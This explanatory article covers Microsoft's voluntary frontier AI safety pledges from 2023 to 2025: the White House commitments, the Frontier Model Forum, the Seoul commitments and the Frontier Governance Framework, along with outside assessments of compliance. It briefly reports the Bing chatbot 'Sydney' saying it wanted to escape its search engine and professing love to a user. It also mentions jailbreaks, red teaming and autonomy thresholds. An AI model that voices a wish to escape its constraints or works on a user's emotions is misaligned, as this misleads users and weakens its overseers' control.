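# Microsoft's frontier AI safety commitments and how outsiders have judged them, 2023–2025

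## Microsoft as developer and as host of OpenAI's models

Microsoft, the American software and cloud-computing company, has since July 2023 made a series of public promises about how it will handle the most capable artificial intelligence models. Broadly, it promised to look for dangerous abilities in a model before release, to protect the model from thieves, and to tell governments and the public how it goes about this. The promises came in four steps:

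- July 2023: Microsoft signs the White House's voluntary AI commitments, adds some of its own, and co-founds the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body.
- May 2024: Microsoft signs the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul.
- February 2025: Microsoft publishes its Frontier Governance Framework, a policy on severe risks from its most capable models.
- February 2026: Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) replaces the first version.

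These commitments are all voluntary. Each is a company's public promise, made to a government or the public, that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, dated 26 October 2023, Microsoft (2023) also supported a globally coordinated licensing regime for highly capable models. No such regime exists, and much of the checking has fallen to outside researchers and journalists. They have had to check whether Microsoft published what it said it would, whether the published text is strong, and whether there is evidence that the company acts on it.

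A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or beyond the capability of the best models then available. That threshold rises as models improve, and each pledge defines it differently. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model, so the pledges treat their theft as a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

Red teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a model before release to find what harm it can do. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). Microsoft has had its own AI Red Team since 2018. The team repeats its attacks because a language model's output varies by chance, so a prompt that does no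 harm on one try may do harm on the next.

### Two roles

Microsoft trains some AI models itself, including Phi, a family of small language models, and more recently the MAI models. By June 2026 it was building frontier models in-house and was free to compete directly with OpenAI, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026).

Microsoft also sells access to models that other companies trained. Businesses can rent these models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service, and build software with them. Ordinary users use the same models in Bing, Windows and Office, often without knowing who made them. The main supplier has been OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Microsoft rolled it out across its products, as Outlook Business reported in *Altman Shrugs Off Musk's GPT-5 Jabs as Microsoft Rolls Out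 Model Across Its Suite*.

A developer has far more control over a model than a host does. The developer chooses the training data, decides when to stop training, and holds the weights. A host usually gets a finished model. It can test the model, put filters around it, restrict who may use it, or refuse to sell it, but it cannot easily change what the model has learned. Even inside Microsoft, only a select few teams had access to OpenAI's weights and code, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Lokmat Times summarised.

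Microsoft's pledges about the models it builds may cover very little of what its customers use. In its October 2023 statement, Microsoft said it was preparing for independent experts to red-team new and highly capable models "that may be trained by Microsoft", with tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity. In the same document, it named OpenAI as the provider of the frontier models it was selling. The promise of outside testing therefore did not cover GPT-4, the model its customers were using.

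OpenAI had done its own red teaming of GPT-4, and it sent the UK government its own answers. Microsoft asked readers to take the two companies' responses together for a full account of how they handled OpenAI's models. The arrangement is reasonable enough for two close partners, but it means an outsider cannot judge Microsoft's conduct on frontier models from Microsoft's promises alone.

A host can still do a lot to limit the risks of another company's model. In 2023 Microsoft switched on its content filter by default for customers using Meta's Llama 2. It went further with Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Microsoft red-teamed that model throughout July 2025, and one unnamed source called some of the early reports "very ugly", according to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*. Microsoft was then working on a private preview for a handful of customers,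 whereas OpenAI's new models mostly reach Azure at the same time as everywhere else. The account rests on anonymous sources, and Microsoft would not provide a comment from a named person. If it is accurate, Microsoft was willing to hold back another company's model because of what its testers found.

### The terms with OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have worked together since 2019. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, according to *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026). The investment did not give Microsoft a vote on OpenAI's board, but Microsoft held an observer's seat for some months after the board fired and then rehired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while regulators were examining such partnerships, according to *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at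 OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny* (Bass, 2024).

The contract between the companies has changed twice since then. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the two renegotiated. According to Lockwood's summary of the deal, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft kept exclusive rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can.

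Exclusivity did not last long after that. On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft (2026) insisted that its exclusive licence was unchanged. By 27 April the companies had published an amended agreement that ended it. These are the terms that Microsoft set out, and they still appear to hold in late 2026:

| Subject | Amended terms |
|---|---|
| Licence to OpenAI's models and products | Runs through 2032, no longer exclusive |
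| Cloud | Microsoft stays the primary partner and products ship first on Azure, with an exception where Microsoft does not support what they need; OpenAI may sell everything through any provider |
| Payments by Microsoft | Microsoft stops sharing revenue with OpenAI |
| Payments by OpenAI | OpenAI keeps sharing revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever its technical progress |
| Ownership | Microsoft remains a major shareholder |

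In July 2026, Malik reported the same terms as new, but they match the April text. Malik also reported that Microsoft had recently added Claude models, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to parts of its AI assistant, Copilot. Microsoft now has its own frontier models and a second outside supplier, and it depends on OpenAI less than it did when it made its first pledges.

Microsoft and OpenAI remain closely tied financially. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices together.

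Microsoft probably has a strong financial reason not to delay an OpenAI model on safety grounds, and less power to do so than before, though neither company has said this. Under the earlier agreement, some of OpenAI's products for software developers were available only on Azure, so Microsoft could have created a serious obstacle by refusing to host one. OpenAI can now take the same product to another cloud. But Microsoft's promises about first-party models probably cover more than they used to, because it now trains models that might count as frontier ones.

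### The Deployment Safety Board

The companies also set up a joint check on OpenAI's models, the Deployment Safety Board. In its October 2023 statement, which describes how the board works, Microsoft wrote that the companies established the board's processes in 2021, well before any government asked for such a check.

The two companies have agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger a review. The board reviews models that reach a threshold "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment" (their use in another product). Staff prepare detailed records for the board on how they identified, measured and reduced a model's risks. These can include adversarial testing and evaluations by third parties "as appropriate". The review also covers what Microsoft called capability discovery, or finding out what the model can do. Microsoft said that several frontier models,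 including GPT-4, had gone through this process.

After the joint review, Microsoft alone reviews the model inside the finished product, where engineers can add filters and other safeguards and measure whether they work. Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a chatbot built on GPT-4, to a limited number of users in February 2023. Microsoft says it red-teamed the model with OpenAI, and that a separate team of experts then did many rounds of red teaming on the application.

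The launch went badly despite the two reviews. Fortune (2023) reported that, in a long exchange with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape its search engine and declared its love for him. The safeguards Microsoft listed in October included a limit on the number of replies per session, to keep conversations from drifting.

Microsoft's description of the board also gave no values for the thresholds, did not list the members, and did not explain what happens if the board refuses approval. It did not define "release" either, so a trial on a small share of a search engine's real users might or might not count. The published terms of the 2026 agreement leave open whether the board still operates, since all five concern money, ownership, licences and cloud services.

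### The India test

In June 2024 Roose reported in the New York Times that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, had accused Microsoft of bypassing the board. Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He said Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. He said he had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. By his account, the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users and did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

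Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied it, saying the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

The evidence available that month made it hard to know whom to believe. Kokotajlo was partly passing on what colleagues had said. A Microsoft spokesperson had told Semafor in February 2023 that the company's chatbot tests in India began in late 2020 and used "earlier models", so complaints about an odd Bing chatbot there do not by themselves show that it ran on GPT-4. Shaw attributed the approval to a predecessor of the board, but Microsoft had told the UK government that the board's processes dated from 2021 and had covered GPT-4. Perhaps the same body had changed its name.

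Later reporting has mostly supported Kokotajlo. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders' accounts. Hagey writes that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, a claim that both Windows Central and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* repeat. According to the excerpt, Altman did not tell OpenAI's own directors. He also assured them in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one, the excerpt says.

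In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the investigation found that OpenAI had advised against testing GPT-4 in India and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft confirmed the test, which ran on Bing, after initially denying it.

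If so, Shaw's denial was wrong on its central point. The report should be treated with some caution, because Madhyamam is a regional Indian outlet summarising another publication's work. The confirmation it describes also covers only the use of GPT-4. The evidence that the board had not given approval is now fairly good, but it still comes from former insiders and the reporters who interviewed them, not from an admission by Microsoft.

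The test took place in 2022, before Microsoft had signed any of its public pledges, so it did not break them. It allegedly broke a private arrangement with OpenAI. Microsoft's October 2023 statement that GPT-4 had been through the board's review could be literally true if the review came after the India trial and before the launch of Bing Chat, but a reader would not have learned of the trial from it.

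The public heard about it because a former employee, Kokotajlo, talked. He had refused to sign OpenAI's nondisparagement agreement when he left, and was prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million as a result. That same month, Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, described the wider problem in a post that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #8*. Hilton wrote that AI companies reassure people mainly through voluntary commitments, and that "there is no good way for the public to tell" whether a company is keeping them.

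## The 2023 White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

Microsoft made its first public pledge on frontier models on 21 July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Each company promised to:

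1. Red-team its models, using its own staff and outsiders, for risks such as biological, chemical and cyber misuse.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from its own staff.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-made audio and images, for example with watermarks.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits and safety tests.
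7. Research societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build frontier AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, endorsed all eight the same day in Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023).

The commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, so these commitments did not cover GPT-4 or any model Microsoft had trained by then.

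The word "current" is also ambiguous. It could refer to July 2023, in which case the commitments cover any later model more powerful than GPT-4, or to the time of each new model, in which case they cover only models more powerful than all earlier ones. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. It is unclear whether the new wording applies to Microsoft, which signed the earlier version.

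### Microsoft's own list of fourteen

Alongside the White House text, Microsoft (2023) published fourteen commitments of its own. Eleven cover what Microsoft would do itself, and the other three are policies it would support: licensing for highly capable models and the datacentres that run them, "know-your-customer" rules for AI services, and a national registry of high-risk AI systems.

| Promise | Can an outsider check it? | What became of it |
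|---|---|---|
| Outside experts red-team the highly capable models that Microsoft trains, before release | Only if Microsoft publishes enough; it promised summaries to "key stakeholders" | No clear evidence by the end of 2024; new outside testing arrangements in 2026 |
| A safety plan before training such a model | No; Microsoft did not promise to publish it | Unknown |
| A yearly transparency report | Yes | Reports in 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
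| Origin labels on AI-generated images | Yes | Microsoft attaches them |
| Support for licensing | Through its public statements | Clear support in 2023, little sign of it since |
| Support for know-your-customer rules and a registry | Through its public statements | Little sign of either since 2023 |

Microsoft's red-teaming promise varies by product. For high-risk applications, the testers need only be independent of the product team, so they can be Microsoft staff. As in the October 2023 statement, Microsoft promises testers from outside the company only for the highly capable models it trains itself. It did not define "highly capable", so it can decide for each model whether the promise of outside testing applies. For OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft would refer customers to OpenAI's results.

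Microsoft also promises more in some of the headings than in the text beneath them. In the heading of the seventh commitment, it says it "will participate" in an exchange of information about threats to highly capable models, but in the text below it says only that it is "supportive of exploring appropriate models" for such an exchange.

The transparency report is the easiest promise to check, and Microsoft has kept it. The first report came out in May 2024. In the second, Microsoft described pre-release review and red teaming that covered every Phi release and every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI service (Hutson and Crampton, 2025, *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*). This information is useful and covers Microsoft's role as a host as well as a developer, but it is Microsoft's own account. In its overview of the 2026 report, Microsoft counts nearly 20,000 people trained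 in responsible AI and more than 250 clinicians consulted about Copilot Health, a health assistant. These numbers measure activity but don't show whether a review ever delayed a release.

Under Microsoft's detailed licensing proposal, a new regulator would set a threshold based on a model's capability or the computing power used to train it. Above the threshold, developers would have to announce large training runs in advance, assess the risks, and let internal and external experts test the model at several points before release. Datacentre operators would also need a licence and have to meet standards for cyber and physical security.

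The main objection was that such rules would suit Microsoft. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) reported fears among experts and smaller competitors that the cost of compliance would push small firms out and leave the field to OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Microsoft's proposal addresses this by limiting licensing to a small number of very advanced models. That would protect most small developers, though not a small firm trying to reach the frontier.

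Smith continued to support licensing for a while. On 12 September 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that a framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, which included licensing, was "a strong and positive step", according to *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*. Microsoft backed licensing again that October in a statement to the UK government. It seems to have stopped pressing for licensing since then, though it does not appear to have withdrawn its support. In their 2025 post, Hutson and Crampton discuss regulation mainly as something that should help customers adopt AI across borders, and they do not mention licensing, but one post about a different subject is weak evidence of a change of mind.

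### The Frontier Model Forum

On 26 July 2023, five days after the White House event, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body. Microsoft had promised something similar in its second commitment, saying it would work with the same three companies to help find or set up a "focused forum" to recommend standards for evaluating safety risks. Third parties would be able to judge independently whether a company met those standards. The White House's second commitment also required each company to establish or join such a forum.

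The founders gave the Forum three jobs in their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023): identifying best practices, advancing safety research, and helping companies and governments share information. Only organisations that develop and deploy frontier models may join. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024, and the Forum still had the same six members in June 2026. That month its director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations (Meserole, 2026).

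The Frontier Model Forum also publishes short guides to good practice. In early 2025 it released briefs on setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and on reporting the results of biological safety tests. A 2026 brief covers sharing information and reporting incidents (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete product is probably a private channel for sharing information between member companies. All of them signed an agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards); attempts to steal or manipulate models; and worrying new capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had shared all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks.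 It gave no figures and named no companies, so outsiders cannot tell what Microsoft has contributed.

Critics objected to the Forum from the first day. PYMNTS's *Big Tech’s ‘Frontier Model Forum’ Tackles ‘Responsible AI’*, citing the Financial Times, reported the charge that it was a way for the companies to avoid stronger regulation. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, asked Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, about this charge. Fagan thought that nobody who walks into a policymaker's office is an altruist. But he also thought that lawmakers needed the companies' knowledge, since regulators "will always be behind", and that it was up to the lawmakers to resist undue influence.

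Meserole told Congress that the Forum has a policy against lobbying, and he declined to advocate specific measures. In the same testimony, though, he advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information "rather than creating entirely new channels". This policy advice may well be good, but the Forum runs one of the existing channels and would benefit if Congress followed it.

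A better defence is that some information is too dangerous to publish, so rival companies need somewhere private to exchange it. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* made roughly this case, but complained that the full agreement is not public and that outsiders cannot see how, or whether, the Forum would enforce it. A private channel can make models safer, but it does little for accountability. Grading its members is not the Forum's job, but those members help write the practices by which others may judge them.

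### Who would check?

The first reactions to the White House commitments mostly welcomed them but considered them insufficient. O'Brien and Miller noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. James Steyer, who runs the non-profit Common Sense Media, said that many tech companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, wanted enforceable rules from Congress and regulators, as it wrote in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found it notable that the announcement explicitly targeted frontier models.

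The White House never set up a way to monitor the commitments, so researchers eventually assessed compliance themselves. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording, and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by 2024. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator. The researchers ignored press reports and leaks, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

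Microsoft met 22 of the 30 indicators, or 73.3%, compared with a company average of 53.3%. It ranked fourth, behind OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic (80%) and Google (76.7%). Microsoft got full marks for rewarding people who report flaws and for labelling AI-made content. Its worst result was on red teaming, where it met one of three indicators.

These are the eight that it missed:

| Indicator | Why Microsoft got no point |
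|---|---|
| External red teaming | It reported building the capacity, but did not make clear whether outsiders had tested its models |
| Red teaming of all the listed risks | PyRIT, its red-teaming framework, left out model autonomy and self-replication |
| Sharing information with government | It disclosed no channel for sharing information about its own models |
| Insider threat detection | It described no such programme for Phi or its AI services |
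| Reporting safety evaluations | The Phi-4 technical report had safety results, but none for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks |
| Reporting societal risks | The researchers found no relevant evidence |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | It had a responsible AI council, but nothing showed that it empowered its trust and safety team |
| Helping citizens understand AI | A series with the comedian Trevor Noah was a one-off |

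Some of these gaps are more serious than others. Microsoft missed four points that most other companies also missed. No company got the point for helping citizens, and only Google and Inflection got the one for trust and safety teams. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with government or red-teamed for every listed risk.

The missing results on weapons risks look worse, because Microsoft was the only Forum member that did not get the point for safety evaluations. The White House text lets a company withhold results that would be irresponsible to publish, but the other five members still released something.

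Microsoft's failure to earn the point for external red-teaming is also awkward, because it had promised outside testing both to the White House and in its own list. The standard does not seem to have been very high, since Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for taking part in a single public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge.

### How much the score can bear

The score measures what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, clearly obliged companies to publish what they had done, and it accounts for seven of the 30 indicators. Microsoft might have had a good programme for detecting insider threats and kept it private for security reasons. Its fourteen commitments included a promise to monitor its AI systems for data theft by insiders, but the researchers required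 evidence that a company had acted. Meta likewise got no point for merely stating that it intended to act.

Two of Microsoft's 22 points came from belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. The researchers credited members with sharing information with other companies and with having a forum that shares information on risks. But their evidence stopped at the end of 2024, and the members did not sign the Forum's sharing agreement until March 2025. Before that, by the Forum's own account, it had tried out some preliminary briefings based on its members' published work. The two points look generous, and they gave the Forum's six members, who took the top six places, a small advantage over the other companies.

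The ranking is also fragile, because a single indicator separates each of the top four companies from the next and the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements. Microsoft is safely in the leading group, but its exact place within that group means very little.

The biggest problem is that the researchers chose Phi-4 to represent Microsoft when they judged each company by its flagship model at the end of 2024. Such a small model was probably not more powerful overall than GPT-4, so it arguably fell outside the commitments as worded when Microsoft signed them in July 2023. The September wording fits Phi-4 much better, and the researchers relied partly on that version when they decided to use flagships.

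Whether Phi-4 was in scope matters for five of the eight misses: two on red teaming, two on public reporting, and one on insider threats. The White House limited those promises to models in scope. If Phi-4 was out of scope, Microsoft broke none of them through its handling of Phi-4, but it also would not deserve the five points it earned for Phi-4's documentation. A strict reading therefore leaves much less to score and does not raise the 73.3%.

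Judging Microsoft by OpenAI's models instead would have given it credit for another company's work. The researchers still did this to some extent when they gave Microsoft a point for a tool that identifies images made on Azure with DALL-E, an OpenAI model. But they did not count OpenAI's models when scoring Microsoft on sharing information with government. They recommend that future commitments fit a company's role in the supply chain. Microsoft illustrates the need for this because it both develops and hosts models.

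### Testing agreements since the study

Microsoft has since addressed one of its eight misses. On 5 May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, announced testing agreements with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. The agreements let government staff evaluate models before public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often hand over versions with weaker safeguards, or none, so that testers can see what the model can do. Anthropic and OpenAI have had such agreements since 2024, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted, and those agreements earned them their points for sharing information with government. By the same standard, Microsoft would now get that point. It would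 still be fourth, because Google had missed the same indicator and would also gain the point, having signed on the same day.

Microsoft signed a second agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says the work with both institutes will include testing its frontier models and assessing their safeguards, but most of the detail is about joint research into better testing methods. Microsoft did not promise to submit every frontier model before release or to publish what the institutes find. The agreements give Microsoft a way to share information with governments, but the public still has to trust that Microsoft uses it.

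Government testers are independent experts from outside Microsoft, so the same agreements could help it keep its promise of external red teaming. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) has since announced Microsoft's own programme, the External Red Team Alliance, through which the company works with universities, researchers and regional experts to find emerging risks and improve its security testing. The alliance is much closer to an organised external effort than anything Wang and colleagues found. To show that it has kept the 2023 promise, Microsoft would need to name a highly capable model of its own and describe what outsiders tested before its release.

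## The Seoul commitments and the Frontier Governance Framework

The White House commitments required Microsoft to test powerful models for dangerous abilities, but not to decide in advance what result would stop a release. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024 as the AI summit in Seoul opened, were meant to add that requirement. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including all six members of the Frontier Model Forum and companies from China and the United Arab Emirates.

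The full text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Each company promised to:

- assess a frontier model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it, and explain how it chose them;
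- set out how it would keep risks below those thresholds, including how it would protect unreleased model weights;
- in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds;
- publish a safety framework covering all this by the next summit, in France;
- explain what part outsiders play, if any, in judging the framework and whether the company follows it.

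Each company sets its own thresholds and can take input from governments, but doesn't need anyone's approval. The signatories accepted that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Brad Smith's statement for Microsoft praised safety frameworks in general terms and did not mention halting anything.

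The commitments cover general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This is broader than the White House wording, which covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier.

### The first framework, step by step

Microsoft met the deadline, dating the first version of the Frontier Governance Framework to 8 February 2025 in its change log. The company made other announcements ahead of the summit the next day, according to *Microsoft to launch 'responsible AI' foundation in Abu Dhabi* (2025).

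The framework applies to models Microsoft trains itself, not to the OpenAI models it hosts. It tracks three dangerous capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy, or doing expert-level work without supervision. Microsoft rates each capability on four levels. Several of the level descriptions depend on "uplift", or how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools and information.

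| Level | CBRN weapons | Offensive cyberoperations | Advanced autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Does not answer, or gives only public information | Helps gather public information but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Does a few basic tasks, such as software tasks that take a person under an hour |
| Medium | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Partly automates simple attacks, such as phishing, for a low-skilled attacker | Does software tasks worth a few hours of work, but needs a person to fix complex errors |
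| High | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert on a novel threat, or to someone with a science education on a known one | Gives meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium-skilled attacker planning highly disruptive attacks | Does a range of general tasks worth several days of work and fixes complex errors, or does the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
| Critical | Gives an expert meaningful uplift on a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person | Helps a low-skilled attacker exploit major vulnerabilities, or an expert group beat hardened targets | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost |

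Microsoft first screens models with a leading indicator assessment. Under the 2025 version, it screens any model that its teams are optimising for frontier capabilities, any other model that it expects may have them, and any model that took more than 10^26 FLOPs to pre-train. FLOPs are arithmetic operations, a rough measure of a model's scale, and pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

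The screen uses general benchmarks in six areas: general reasoning, science and mathematics, reasoning over long documents, spatial understanding, autonomy and tool use, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft treats these abilities as precursors of dangerous ones, though they are not dangerous in themselves. It picks benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, so that improvements are visible. It runs the screen during pre-training, after pre-training and before release, and then at least every six months.

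A model that shows frontier capabilities goes on to the deeper capability assessment. In 2025 Microsoft defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six areas, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. Microsoft can therefore stop after the initial screening if a model only equals its best rival, even though the Seoul commitments count that model as frontier AI. The case for this is that a model adds little risk if it adds nothing to what people can already get. But that depends on the rival's developer having tested and restricted its own model properly. A second supplier with weaker safeguards could also give an attacker what the first one refused.

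In the deeper assessment, Microsoft tests directly for the three tracked capabilities. To get as much out of the model as they can, testers may train it further on the task, connect it to tools or run several copies together, using resources comparable to those of the attackers they are considering. Outside experts take part "as appropriate". Microsoft then considers how society and institutions might limit the harm, and how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Finally, it gives the model a rating for each capability.

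Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium with its usual safeguards. If any rating is high, Microsoft must protect the model against most cybercrime groups and insider threats by restricting access to the weights, encrypting them, and having red-teamers try to steal them. Microsoft promised its strongest security for models rated critical but said the methods still need work. These methods will "likely" include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how much data can leave the network that holds the weights.

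In addition to securing the model, Microsoft can train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor for abuse, or release it to trusted users first. It then tests the model again, and every rating must now be low or medium. The Seoul commitments include a promise not to build or release an intolerably risky model. Microsoft's version is to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", until its safeguards are good enough.

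The executives in charge of Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. Staff must first make the case to them that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh it, and that the safeguards and documentation are adequate. Microsoft promised to publish the model's risk classification and information about its abilities, limits and evaluations, but it may withhold dangerous details and trade secrets.

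Microsoft said it described its thresholds in words, with few numbers, because the science of testing is young and it wanted flexibility. It did not explain why it set each threshold where it did, although the Seoul commitments call for such an explanation.

### A worked example

Suppose Microsoft trains a model for software engineering. Given a description of a new feature, the model does four days of an engineer's work, finds and fixes its own mistakes, and returns working code. It can do nearly all coding tasks as well as an expert and scores far above every other model on software benchmarks.

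Under the 2025 framework, Microsoft would have to screen this model because its teams were optimising it for one of the six areas. The benchmark scores would count as a significant jump and trigger the deeper assessment. On autonomy, the model is clearly beyond medium, which covers a few hours of work with a person stepping in when something complicated goes wrong. It would rate high because it can do the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level. It would rate critical only if it could run all of AI research and development.

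A slightly weaker model would be harder to classify. If it could do four days of work on websites but was poor at other kinds of programming, it would be too capable for medium but not clearly high, because it could not do "the vast majority" of coding tasks or a range of general ones.

After the high rating, Microsoft would have to tighten security around the model's weights and bring the rating down to medium before release. This is at least conceivable for weapons, because Microsoft can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents and still sell it for other uses. For autonomy, the dangerous ability is also what customers would pay for. Microsoft could sensibly limit the model to trusted customers, log its actions and make a person approve risky steps, but the model would still be able to do four days of work by itself. A strict reading of the framework would require Microsoft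 to make the model less capable or keep it off the market.

Microsoft probably would not have to read the framework that strictly. Although the rating is called "pre-mitigation", the assessment behind it can take into account potential safeguards in the surrounding system and how much the model adds to tools people already have. If a free model could already do three days of work, Microsoft could argue that its own model adds little and rate it medium from the start. If a rival had released an equally good coding model a month earlier, Microsoft's model might not count as a significant jump in capability, and Microsoft might never have to apply the autonomy thresholds.

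The executives would then decide whether the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. Microsoft's internal auditors and board oversee the process, but nobody outside the company has to approve the decision. Microsoft also did not specify whether it would publish the risk rating from before or after safeguards, so the public might see "medium" without learning that the model was first rated "high."

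### The laws that now require a framework

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve such frameworks, observed that lawmakers increasingly use them to hold companies to account. California was the first American state to do so. Its governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), and the law took effect in January 2026.

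In SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the California legislature found that voluntary frameworks were already standard practice among the major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law's main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

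California also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Microsoft's framework does not define harm in numbers.

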